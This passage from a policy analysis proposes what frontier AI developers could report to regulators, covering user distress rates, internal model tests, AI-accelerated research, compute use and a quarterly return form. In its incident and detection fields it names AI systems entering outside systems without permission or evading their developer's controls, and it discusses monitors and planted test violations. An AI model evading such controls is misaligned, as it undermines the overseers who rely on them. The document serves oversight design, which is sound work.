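A rise in signs of distress could still mean that chatbots were harming people, that unhappy people were turning to them for help, or that detection had improved. Health surveys and hospital records would help to tell these explanations apart, but only developers can supply information about the conversations.

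Data on how well the chatbot responds is easier to interpret than data on how many users are unwell. OpenAI said that in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rate of responses that fell short of its own standards had fallen by 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both 65% reductions, but the first would leave ten times as many poor responses.

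A common standard for judging responses is possible but would be imperfect. OpenAI had psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians rate its models' responses in mental health conversations, and they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. If several clinicians rated the same sample from every developer, their disagreements would at least affect all companies similarly.

The safeguards in the hypothetical Dutch request, such as combining small groups and checking samples in a secure environment, would also protect users' privacy here.

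### Tests of models used only inside the company

Public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up its own development, as Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*. Evidence of that speedup has to come from inside the companies. The summaries of internal-use risk that Cal OES receives could help, but California's law does not require companies to base them on common tests.

The best voluntary evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,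 points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warns that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

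His second reason is a good one for limiting publication, but not for withholding the evidence from an authority that can protect it. Test scores are hard to collect on a form because companies choose different tests, results depend on the software around the model, and a test stops being informative once models reach the top of its scale. Inspectors who can question the company's staff will therefore learn more from the results than a statistician who has only a table of scores.

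Inspectors could still use regular company reports to decide where to look. Each report could state how many unreleased models the company uses internally, when staff began using them, and which safety tests the company had completed by then. Chan and colleagues also suggest listing what AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a training run or changing the code of a live product. Official permissions may differ from what happens in practice, but a company that removed a requirement for human approval would have to report the change.

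### How the six items rank

| Rank | Item | Does only the developer hold it? | Can companies define it alike? | Can outsiders check it? | Would it change a judgement? | Is the cost acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incidents with the activity behind them | Mostly | Yes, with detailed rules | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Computing power by use | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in confidence |
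| 3 | Distress or dependence | Yes | With difficulty | Partly, from samples | Yes | Yes, as totals |
| 4 | Use by country, sector and occupation | Partly | Yes, except occupation | Partly | Mainly alongside other data | Yes, as totals |
| 5 | AI's share of AI research | Yes | Not yet | Not without wide access | Yes | Yes, in confidence |
| 6 | Test results for internal models | Yes | No | Only by inspection | Yes | Only with very few readers |

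The items are ranked by how well a standard form could collect them, not by importance. AI-led research and internal models may well have the largest effects on the list, but a single number for either would be easy to misread. Usage totals rank fairly low because they are rarely enough to answer a question by themselves, although calculating distress rates requires them.

### Gaming and overload

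Companies will adjust to any measure that has consequences. Stein and colleagues warn that reporting misuse could give companies a reason to detect less of it. Chan and colleagues think a developer might understate automation for fear of government intervention. It could do so easily by having an employee click "approve" at several points in a task that Claude or another model now leads, which could move the task to a lower level of automation without changing who does the work.

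Companies may also be tempted to overstate their figures for AI-led research, because a high figure can impress investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its own figure. An official should not assume that a company's errors are always in the same direction.

Combining measures makes manipulation harder. A company that claimed little automation while its internal AI systems used a rapidly growing share of its computing power would have to explain the discrepancy. A company that stopped looking for incidents would catch fewer of those planted as tests.

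Outsiders could also repeat part of the work by rating a random sample of research tasks. With 400 tasks, they could estimate a share of around 26% to within about four percentage points. They would need access to internal records. Anthropic has said it will give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The company could end that arrangement unless a law required it to continue.

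A monitoring body can learn less from more data if it has no time to read them. If Anthropic forwarded every transcript its second monitor flagged, the body would receive more than 5 million a year from one company. If Anthropic sent only those its own staff reviewed, the body would receive about 2,600, but Anthropic would decide which cases officials saw. A better compromise would be to collect totals for everything, full reports on serious incidents, and a small random sample of the rest.

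Stein and colleagues recommend repeating a cycle of requesting a figure, analysing it, judging whether it was useful, and revising the question. This is sensible for a new subject, but each revision makes the figures harder to compare over time. A monitoring body could keep a small set of core questions unchanged for several years and experiment with a few temporary ones.

### A minimal quarterly return

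Every large frontier developer, as California defines the term, would complete the return, with a shorter version for companies that host other developers' models. The last column gives each item's likely status under the EU AI Act's purpose limits.

| Field | Definition | What the public sees | Could the AI Office require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Monthly active users and conversations by country; volume of business use by sector | Rounded totals for each developer | User numbers, probably; the rest is doubtful |
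| Purpose | Share of a random sample of conversations in each of ten categories set by the monitoring body | Industry averages | Doubtful |
| Agent activity | Hours agents ran for customers, for internal work and in tests | Ranges | Probably, alongside incidents |
| Incidents | Episodes in which an AI system entered an outside system without permission or evaded its developer's controls, by severity and by who discovered them | Rate per million agent hours for each developer | Probably |
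| Detection | Share of planted violations that the developer's monitoring caught | Industry range | Probably |
| Computing power | Operations used for training, experiments, internal AI systems and customers | Industry shares | Yes for training; the rest is doubtful |
| Distress | Weekly users per 100,000 with signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, or dependence; share of sampled responses below a common standard | Rates for each developer | Probably, for the scientific panel |
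| AI-led research | Share of 400 random research tasks that outside raters put at level 4 or 5 | Industry range | Only with a clear link to systemic risk |
| Internal models | Number of unreleased models in use, date use began, safety tests completed, and actions allowed without human approval | Industry total for the number of models | Only with a clear link to systemic risk |

Each return should also state which version of each definition the company used. An independent statistical body should receive the returns and keep them confidential, except where there is an imminent threat to life. The law should list in advance which figures the body will publish.

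In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission comes closest to having the necessary power, because its study orders could probably cover every field in the table. But its commissioners could end the series at any time, and it has no general power to share confidential answers with a statistical body.

The UK's Office for National Statistics is better suited, because its power to compel data exists for producing statistics. It is less certain that the office could make an American company hand over records held outside the UK. Cal OES could not require the return at all.

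A new statute would therefore be the only secure basis for the full return. In the meantime, the FTC could send the return to nine or fewer of the largest developers, which would avoid the need for White House approval. It could publish the totals for users and incidents first.
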